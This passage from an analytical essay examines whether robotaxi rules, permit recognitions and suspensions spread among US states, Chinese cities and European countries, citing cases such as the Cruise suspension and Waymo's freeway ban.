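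Yet several states that were permissive early on have since tightened their rules. Texas let companies operate without a state agency's approval from 2017, but its 2025 law requires authorisation. Arizona and Nevada, which also admitted driverless cars early, passed new laws in 2025 too. According to News From The States' *With more self-driving cars on the road* (2025), that year's measures across the country included rules on insurance, permits, licensing and testing, although many mainly updated definitions. Already in 2023, when 25 states considered new rules in six months, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) warned the industry not to lose ground in states that had once favoured it.

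A simple race to the bottom can't explain this tightening, but the tightening doesn't show that states learned from each other either. Waymo was already carrying passengers in Austin when Texas passed its 2025 law, so Texan legislators could have been reacting to what they saw on their own streets rather than to other states' laws. A company that already has a fleet may also welcome a permit requirement, because it can meet the conditions more easily than a newcomer. WilmerHale's criticism of the SAVE Act cites repeated warnings from the federal antitrust authorities that states sometimes use safety as a pretext for keeping competitors out.

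Competition could also limit how much a state tightens its law without stopping it from doing so. Texas now requires authorisation, but a company still has far less to prove there than in California. Once a company has built depots and hired staff in Austin, a modest new requirement is unlikely to drive it away, whereas the same requirement in 2017 might have sent it to Arizona. States may therefore compete hardest before the cars arrive and have more freedom to learn afterwards.

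Most statistical studies of diffusion can't test whether states copied each other's provisions, because they record only whether a state has a law. An ordinary event history analysis would record Texas as an adopter in 2017 and leave out what its legislature did in 2025. Researchers would have to compare the provisions one by one and check committee records for the states that legislators cited. California's 2026 rules offer a good test, since other states can see how well its new police notices to manufacturers and its power to restrict a fleet work in practice. If permissive states adopt these measures after the first results, without any federal requirement, that will be stronger evidence of learning than the number of states with a law.

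## Do countries and cities follow each other when no rule requires it?

Shenzhen's officials have described their copying in writing, whereas researchers who study American states have to infer it from dates and matching clauses. In October 2025 the city published a draft of new testing rules (Greg, 2025, *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing*). In a note explaining the draft, the transport bureau wrote that it had studied the rules of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and adopted the parts it found reasonable. The bureau also proposed to accept tests that a company had passed elsewhere, to attract companies from the rest of China. Shenzhen was learning from rival cities in order to compete with them, so the two motives are hard to separate from outside.

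### Chinese cities that accept each other's tests

A robotaxi with a permit from one Chinese city normally can't drive itself into the next, because each city applies its own rules, according to Feng's *Southern China to allow cross-city robotaxis as part of Greater Bay Area*. On 27 December 2024, four districts in Guangdong province agreed to make an exception: Nansha in Guangzhou, Qianhai and Bao'an in Shenzhen, and the island of Hengqin in Zhuhai. A company with a permit from any one of them may use the open roads of the other three, according to TechNode's *China announces mutual recognition of self driving car permits in greater bay* (2024).

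The agreement doesn't cover every permit holder. The districts at first admitted four companies: Pony.ai, Baidu's Apollo Go, Ruqi Mobility and Cowa Robot, according to GD Today's *New agreement to boost autonomous driving cross-region cooperation in GBA*. These companies gain mainly from the new journeys they can sell. Pony.ai said it would be able to take passengers to airports and railway stations in other cities. TechNode reported that Hong Kong and Macau were expected to join.

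Shanghai and its neighbours have moved more slowly. In August 2023 China's economic planning agency announced that key districts of Shanghai and parts of Jiangsu and Zhejiang provinces would recognise each other's test licences and results, according to MLex's *Shanghai, neighboring provinces will mutually recognize road-testing results of smart vehicles* (2023). More than two years later, Shanghai's official annual report for 2025 described recognition only with Suzhou, in Jiangsu. One passage says the two cities have achieved mutual recognition of road tests, while another says they are still promoting mutual recognition of testing qualifications. They have at least connected test roads between Shanghai's Jiading district and two towns under Suzhou.

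Around Beijing, companies got a joint permit instead of having one government recognise another's approval. In January 2024, three government bodies gave Pony.ai permission to run lorries with driverless technology on the Beijing and Tianjin sections of one expressway (Du, 2024, *Pony.ai secures historic permit for self-driving trucks*). The expressway also crosses Hebei province, which was the last of the three to open its section to testing (Gabriella, *Hebei province opens first expressway section for intelligent connected vehicle tests*).

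### What a newcomer to Shenzhen must repeat

Shenzhen is the clearest example of what companies save when a city recognises tests done elsewhere. Its regulation on intelligent connected vehicles lets a company that has tested a car in another Chinese city submit its old application papers and test records, with a new safety declaration for Shenzhen. City officials then confirm the papers, and the traffic police issue temporary plates. The clause appears to date from the original 2022 regulation, since it isn't among the substantive changes the city made in 2026.

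The table shows how Shenzhen's draft testing rules of October 2025 would have treated such a company. The final rules may differ in detail.

| Step | Does a record from another city count? |
|---|---|
| Tests of the driving functions | Yes, for the same model, though officials may add tests for local conditions |
| Safety declaration | No, the company writes a new one for Shenzhen |
| Choice of roads | No, newcomers start on the simplest of four classes of road |
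| 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated driving before carrying passengers or goods | No, the car must drive on the roads it will serve |
| 30,000 km of automated driving before tests with an empty driver's seat | Not specified |

A test car that covers 200 km a day would drive the 1,000 km in five days, so waiving this step would save little time. The 30,000 km would take 150 days. A company with a long record would therefore save about five months if Shenzhen counts distance driven in Guangzhou, but otherwise it would mainly save the fees and weeks spent on repeated function tests. The draft doesn't specify whether that distance counts, and for a developer planning to enter several cities, this matters more than all the steps on which the draft is clear.

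A Shanghai consultation draft leaves officials more discretion. They "may" shorten the procedure and drop some tests for a company that holds a permit from another city, or for a car in the national Level 3 pilot. A company won't know how much officials will waive until it applies, so it can't plan around a waiver.

### The June declaration in Europe

European governments have promised to work towards something like the Guangdong agreement. On 8 June 2026 transport ministers signed a declaration, drafted by Germany, France and Luxembourg, on large-scale cross-border testing of automated vehicles, according to electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026). Most of the press counted 17 countries, but the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026) lists 18. The difference is probably Lithuania,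 which is missing from Travel Tomorrow's list of 17.

The signatories agreed to work together on common approval principles and on coordinating their permit procedures. One group of officials will look for minimum criteria that a vehicle must meet to enter the test areas, and will "strive for mutual recognition of approvals", according to the Council of the EU's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A second group will coordinate projects in public transport and freight. The EU has set aside €20 million for digital infrastructure to support them.

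The declaration is not binding, so it doesn't oblige France, for example, to admit a shuttle with a German test permit or to change its traffic law so that the shuttle can run without a driver. Neither the Commission nor the Council gave a date for any recognition between the countries. The day before the signing, VDA (2026), the German carmakers' association, called the declaration a positive signal but asked for "greater mutual recognition of approvals". The signatories agreed only to strive for this.

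Similar past promises have achieved little. In 2016 governments agreed on the Declaration of Amsterdam to prevent a patchwork of rules, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *What is the Declaration of Amsterdam on selfdriving and connected vehicles*. In 2017, 29 countries signed a letter of intent to cooperate on cross-border test sites, according to I-SENSE's *EU and EEA Member States sign up for cross border experiments*. Nine years later a robotaxi company still has to deal with each country separately. One reason is that national governments decide how vehicles must behave towards other road users. A policy paper published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, warns that this could produce conflicting requirements.

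The new declaration has a better chance than its predecessors, because companies now have vehicles to send across the border and the UN regulation gives officials a common technical text. But whether a government has signed doesn't reliably show how open its roads are. Spain isn't a signatory, yet the Chinese company WeRide is involved in services in Madrid.

### Companies that carry their record abroad

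Robotaxi companies have expanded without waiting for governments to recognise each other's permits. The table lists some of the main steps in the expansion of Pony.ai, WeRide and Waymo. "Order only" marks a step that came after a permit elsewhere, with no known evidence that officials relied on that permit.

| Date | Company and place | What it could do | Link to an earlier permit |
|---|---|---|---|
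| 2018 | Pony.ai, Beijing | Test two cars | First permit there |
| June 2019 | Pony.ai and WeRide, Guangzhou | Test on public roads | Order only |
| October 2021 | Pony.ai, Beijing | Test without a driver | Next stage in the same city |
| 2023 | WeRide, United Arab Emirates | Test on public roads | Order only |
| August 2023 | Waymo, San Francisco | Sell driverless rides | Next stage in the same state |
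| December 2024 | Pony.ai, four Guangdong districts | Use one permit in all four | Recognised by agreement |
| January 2025 | Pony.ai, Beijing expressways | Test without a driver | Next stage in the same city |
| April 2025 | Waymo, Tokyo | Map the streets with human drivers | Order only |
| July 2025 | WeRide, Riyadh | Carry passengers with a safety operator | Order only |
| November 2025 | WeRide, Abu Dhabi | Sell driverless rides | Next stage in the same country |
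| December 2025 | WeRide, Dubai | Carry passengers with a specialist on board | Order only |
| April 2026 | Pony.ai, Zagreb | Serve the public with ten cars | Order only |
| September 2026 | Waymo, Munich | Announce test drives | Order only |

The early Chinese entries come from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试2018年度工作报告*, TechNode's *长沙推进自动驾驶路测 一次性为5企业发49张测试牌照* (2019) and Gabriella's *Baidu, Pony.ai greenlighted driverless road test in Beijing*. The Croatian entry draws on Travel Tomorrow and China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026).

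A company's testing record in a city helps it win further approval there. Beijing opened some of its expressways to robotaxi tests with safety staff in September 2024, and Pony.ai began driverless tests on them four months later, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways* (2025). The company had been testing in the city since 2018, and officials could check its data for themselves.

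An operator's record in one jurisdiction counts for much less in another, even one nearby. A month after WeRide began selling driverless rides in Abu Dhabi, it started in Dubai, about an hour and a half's drive away, with a specialist in the car. In London, no operator had finished the first stage of the permit process by early September 2026, not even Waymo, despite its American record.

Hong Kong also took Baidu through the same stages as a beginner, though possibly faster. By late 2024 Baidu had more than a decade of development behind it and was running cars in Wuhan with nobody inside. But it began in Hong Kong with a single car in North Lantau, near the airport, with a backup operator in the driver's seat. Xinhua reported in January 2026 that the company had since grown to ten cars running at once, driven more than 80,000 km and moved into denser districts. Officials had raised the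 speed limit on some test roads to 50 km/h, and planned to remove the operators from the cars during 2026 and leave only remote staff.

A company's record abroad may still determine whether it gets to apply. Officials in Zagreb or Riyadh would be unlikely to invite a company that had never run a robotaxi. But this influence is difficult to prove, because companies with good technology would win permits in many places even if no regulator knew about the others' decisions. Suppose half of all companies have a good system and win 80% of their applications anywhere, while the other half win 20%. If regulators ignore one another, a company that won its first permit will win its next application 68% of the time, and a company that failed the first time will win 32% of the time. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first permit had doubled the company's chances.

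Business partners also explain some of the sequence. Pony.ai reached Zagreb through a service that Uber launched, and its planned trial in Luxembourg involves the ride-hailing company Bolt and the carmaker Stellantis. Pony.ai's chief executive, Peng Jun, told China Daily that the aim in Luxembourg was "validating Pony.ai's technology in local traffic scenarios", which is consistent with the company expecting officials to want local evidence.

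### Laws with a foreign model

Governments adopt each other's legal ideas more readily than they accept each other's permits, and officials sometimes acknowledge the source. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart began reviewing the law for the British government. They proposed that a company should take responsibility for every automated driving system, and borrowed their term for that company, "automated driving system entity", from Australia's National Transport Commission. Britain's 2024 act kept the idea but called the company an "authorised self-driving entity".

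Australia has been slower to legislate. Its government plans a national safety law with one regulator for automated vehicles, so that a company would not need to satisfy each state about its driving system. GlobalAutoRegs lists the "proposed framework" as a discussion item at a UN drafting group's meeting in Sydney in October 2026. Britain has therefore put an Australian idea at least partly into force before Australia has. When Australia legislates, it will be able to look at how British regulators used the idea, which will make it hard to tell which country is following the other.

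Switzerland is the best European example of a country that legislated after Germany and reached a similar result. Since 1 March 2025 Swiss law has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes. Federal officials deal with the vehicle, the cantons approve the routes, and a person in a control centre monitors the vehicles. German law has the same three elements. Swiss officials surely knew the German law, but the similarity doesn't prove that they copied it, because both countries are federations in which regional authorities already control most roads. Each might have divided the work this way on its own.

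Shared wording can also mislead about who borrowed from whom. Britain's act and the UN regulation both refer to a careful and competent driver. British criminal law has measured dangerous driving against "a competent and careful driver" since 1991, so the UN may well have taken the phrase from Britain rather than the reverse.

### The same technology and the same companies

Chinese cities' rules look alike for a different reason. Beijing issued its testing policy in December 2017, and the national ministries followed with trial rules in April 2018. Local authorities then wrote their own versions under the national rules, and more than 26 provinces and cities had done so by the time of the ministries' note on revising those rules. A researcher who had only the dates might mistake this for a policy spreading from Beijing to one city after another. A draft of the revised rules allows local authorities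 to write detailed rules based on the national ones and adapted to local conditions.

Details in the cities' rules confirm that they draw on the same national sources. Shenzhen's draft contains the national requirement of 240 hours or 1,000 km, and Shanghai's draft limits each remote safety officer to three cars, as the transport ministry's guidance does. In 2026 Shenzhen replaced the definitions of automation levels in its regulation with a reference to the national standard. The cities could have written these provisions without reading each other's rules, although Shenzhen's note shows that its officials did read other cities' rules.

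Cities can look as if they are following each other when companies apply in many places at once. In June 2019 Changsha issued 49 test licences one day after Guangzhou issued 24. Changsha's officials can't have learned anything from Guangzhou's tests overnight. Both cities wanted to attract the industry, and Baidu and its rivals were seeking permits across the country.

The same explanation applies between countries. Germany, Japan, China and Switzerland all require a human in a supporting role, because a driverless car may lose its connection or meet a blocked road and need help. Their legislators would probably have arrived at that rule without reading each other's laws, particularly as the same few companies were explaining their systems to all of them.

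Comparative research gives limited support to the idea that national laws are converging. In *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2019), Araz Taeihagh and Hazel Si Min Lim found that most governments had avoided strict measures against the technology's risks in order to encourage its development, and had mainly set up councils and working groups. Britain and Germany had passed laws on liability, while most other countries had only acknowledged the problem. Governments were more alike in their caution about regulating than in their laws, and the study predates nearly all the statutes now in force.

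Those statutes have since come to regulate more of the same things, but their requirements still differ widely, as with the test mileages in California and China. Such numbers are the best place to look for copying, because the technology doesn't dictate them. If another country adopted China's limit of three cars per supervisor, the match would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

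## Do suspensions and refusals spread as well?

Since 2023, authorities in the United States and China have suspended, narrowed or frozen robotaxi permits after several incidents. The effects often reached other places, usually through decisions by the company or a national authority. Neighbouring regulators rarely acted themselves.

### The Cruise suspension

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her another 20 feet, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). The software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

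California's DMV accused Cruise of leaving out the dragging. Officials had not seen the complete footage, according to *Cruise robotaxi permit suspended in California* (Crowe, 2023), but Cruise said it had shared the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had known about the dragging when they met regulators and had meant to let the video show it. The video did not play properly in some of those meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV wrote in its suspension order that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency.

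On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, effective immediately and with no set end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports that Cruise had five days to appeal. Instead, within three days it grounded its driverless cars nationwide, saying it wanted to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

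NHTSA had already opened an investigation that month into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, according to GM Authority's *California Suspends GM's Cruise Driverless Operations In San Francisco* (2023). In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. A year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its reports under the federal crash-reporting order had left out the dragging. It then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

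### What the other states did

Cruise had also been running driverless cars in Phoenix, Austin and Houston, but neither Arizona nor Texas appears to have suspended it. Texas did not yet issue authorisations that it could suspend. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's permission to test in March 2018, eight days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

The Tempe crash also led to the clearest case of an accident in one place changing a decision in another. Uber had no test cars in Boston, but officials there asked the companies that did to pause testing, and they did so briefly.

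In 2024 Cruise began driving again with people at the wheel, first in Phoenix and then in Dallas and Houston, so Arizona and Texas had not closed their roads to it. That December General Motors stopped funding the service. Caixin Global's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) links the decision to the San Francisco crash, while General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. Both explanations are plausible, because a year without driverless service had let Waymo pull far ahead.

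Legislatures took little notice of the crash, and in the following year three states passed laws allowing fully autonomous vehicles. Even California confined its suspension to Cruise and let Waymo expand into Los Angeles the next March.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

The order of 11 November 2026 that took Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways has no force in other states, but Waymo paused freeway rides in every market where it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The pause therefore extended the effect of California's order to Arizona, Florida and Texas.

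Waymo had already stopped its freeway service once in 2026. It halted the rides in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed service from late July, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. The DMV mentioned "a prior restriction" in its statement on the November ban, while Waymo described the May halt as voluntary. The incidents behind the recall occurred in both Phoenix and the Bay Area, and Waymo said it had notified state and federal regulators (eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Arizona's officials therefore had evidence from their own freeways, but there is no record of an order from them.

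Nor did the recall put off Nevada's regulators, who were still deciding whether to admit Waymo and approved it in August.

Regulators have responded more to trouble on their own streets. ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in Houston a Waymo car tried to go the wrong way down a carpool lane in March 2026, and another drove into flood water in April. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the state's new licensing rules to robotaxis that blocked ambulance and fire crews. The legislature passed the underlying law in 2025, so the 2026 incidents can explain only how officials now apply it.

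Incidents in one city can affect robotaxis in others when NHTSA responds to them. Its July letter about blocked emergency crews went to robotaxi companies generally and asked for changes by the end of the month, according to KLVI's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). A federal recall also covers the affected cars in every state.

### Two incidents in China

On 6 December 2025 a robotaxi run by Hello, a Chinese transport company, crashed in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, and two people went to hospital. The authorities suspended the local service and police ordered technical tests of the car, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). The service was still suspended when the database added the case in June 2026.

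Hello's app also refused bookings in Liyang, in another province, according to Jiemian News' *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*. It is unclear whether the city or the company had stopped the cars there. Jiemian News also reports that a week before the crash, a Zhuzhou passenger had said that her Hello car hit another vehicle and drove on for about 200 metres. Two years earlier, Cruise's car in San Francisco had also kept moving after a collision. An examiner in Hunan who knew the details of that crash would have had good reason to test for the same fault.

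China did not impose a national halt after the Zhuzhou crash, but it did in April 2026, after the Wuhan outage. The outage hurt nobody, but the central ministries probably saw it as the larger risk. Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* reports that other companies could keep running their existing cars while officials analysed the failure. This is the only case here in which an incident in one city changed official decisions across a whole country, and the ministries imposed the change from above.

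### What a company's own pause hides

| Incident | First official response | Time from incident | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Arizona suspended testing | 8 days | Uber had already stopped everywhere; Boston asked other companies to pause |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | California suspended driverless permits | 22 days | Cruise stopped nationwide within 3 days of the order |
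| Hello, Zhuzhou, December 2025 | Local authorities suspended the service | Not known | Bookings also stopped in Liyang |
| Baidu, Wuhan, March 2026 | Ministries froze new permits | Up to 4 weeks | The freeze covered the whole country |
| Waymo, Bay Area freeways, November 2026 | California barred it from freeways | 6 days | Waymo left freeways in three other states within 6 days of the order |

In the three American cases, the first regulator took between six and 22 days to act. Uber stopped everywhere the day after its crash, and Cruise and Waymo did so within a week of the first order. If another state had needed two or three weeks to decide, the cars would already have stopped. The lack of orders from Arizona or Florida therefore doesn't prove that their officials were unconcerned. They may have been about to act, or may have asked the company privately to stop. Waymo says it is working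 with California's DMV "and other state officials" to resume freeway service, but those officials could be in Phoenix or at other agencies in California.

Five cases are too few to estimate how often suspensions or refusals spread, and the list leaves out incidents after which nobody acted. Waymo's return to the freeways could provide better evidence. If the company wants to resume in Phoenix while California's ban still stands, Arizona will have to decide whether to accept evidence that did not satisfy California.

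### New York

New York has refused driverless taxis before any had operated there. State law requires a person at the wheel. In early 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the proposal in February, according to IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. In the city, the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions oppose Waymo, according to Popa's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026).

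Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million on lobbying the state in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). That figure overstates the spending on driverless cars, because $12.7 million of it came from an Uber-backed group campaigning on insurance. In September a new Waymo-backed group began campaigning in the name of traffic safety. Its supporters include Mark Schroeder, who used to run the state's motor vehicle department (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

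The safety evidence has moved in Waymo's favour but is still disputed. In July a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's hired cars. The team retracted the study after Waymo pointed out errors. The revised version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). Schwartz still sees problems. The comparison is also imperfect because Waymo's record comes from other cities, and Manhattan's traffic might be harder for its cars.

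### Boston and Minneapolis

In the spring of 2026, Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey's office dropped a planned provision in an economic development bill that would have worked as an operating permit for companies like Waymo. It did so after meeting labour leaders, including those of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in the Boston area, and several groups warned a transportation committee about jobs and safety (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*). Driverless taxis remain unlawful in Massachusetts, and the state says it will keep talking to both sides.

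Disability groups are on both sides of the dispute. Organisations of blind people have tended to support driverless cars, which would let their members travel without depending on a driver who may refuse a guide dog. Some advocates for wheelchair users object that most of these cars have no ramp and nobody on board to secure a wheelchair.

Boston councillors proposed in 2025 that every driverless taxi carry a human safety operator. Minneapolis took up a similar idea a year later, with monitors paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The council scheduled its final vote for 1 October 2026, and the mayor, who had criticised the measure, could veto it (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judges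 that protecting drivers' jobs mattered even more than safety.

Minneapolis may have followed Boston, but the resemblance could also come from unions such as the Teamsters, which have asked for human operators in several states. They may be spreading the idea much as General Motors' lobbyists once spread its bill. Concern about jobs has slowed robotaxis in China too. Caixin Global dates a "policy cooling-off period" there to mid-2024, when the public was debating the loss of drivers' jobs.

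All these places had access to the same safety figures as Nevada. Waymo publishes its results, and by June 2026 it reported 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Nevada's commissioners and New York's politicians therefore differ mostly because of who would lose work and how well those people are organised. A new safety study is unlikely to change that.

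### What regulators could tell each other

Better information would matter more to regulators who already have the cars on their roads. Buckley and colleagues describe separate reporting systems at NHTSA, two Californian agencies and the state of Arizona, as well as the San Francisco Fire Department's incident reports. The cities, states and companies they interviewed stressed the need for consistent data.

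The federal order doesn't fill the gap, because it collects only crash reports. Waymo's cars hit nobody when they entered the closed stretch of Route 101 in November, so an Arizona official would not have learned of it from those reports. The June recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but the service had already stopped by then.

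Pooling such reports would expose a fault sooner. Suppose a fault sends a car into a closed work zone once every 5 million freeway miles, and a company drives 2 million freeway miles a month in each of five markets. Each regulator would expect 0.4 incidents a month. In any given month, it would have about a 6% chance of seeing two or more, enough to suspect a pattern. An office that received the reports from all five markets would have about a 59% chance.

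Safety files are harder to share, because companies treat much of the content as trade secrets and many states have nobody qualified to read them. Countries in the 1958 Agreement must give each other the information behind an approval on request, and Nordic officials were able to raise their doubts about Tesla with the Dutch authority. American states have no similar duty to one another. A modest start would be to require a company restricted by one authority to tell, within a day, all the others that license it. California's freeway order took effect six days before the public heard of it. Under such a rule, officials in Phoenix, Miami and Austin would have known within a day.

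Sharing would also give companies a stronger motive to hide things, because a company could lose its permits in ten states instead of one after a single honest report. Cruise's two federal penalties came to $2 million, when General Motors had already spent more than $10 billion on the company. Penalties that small would not deter concealment.
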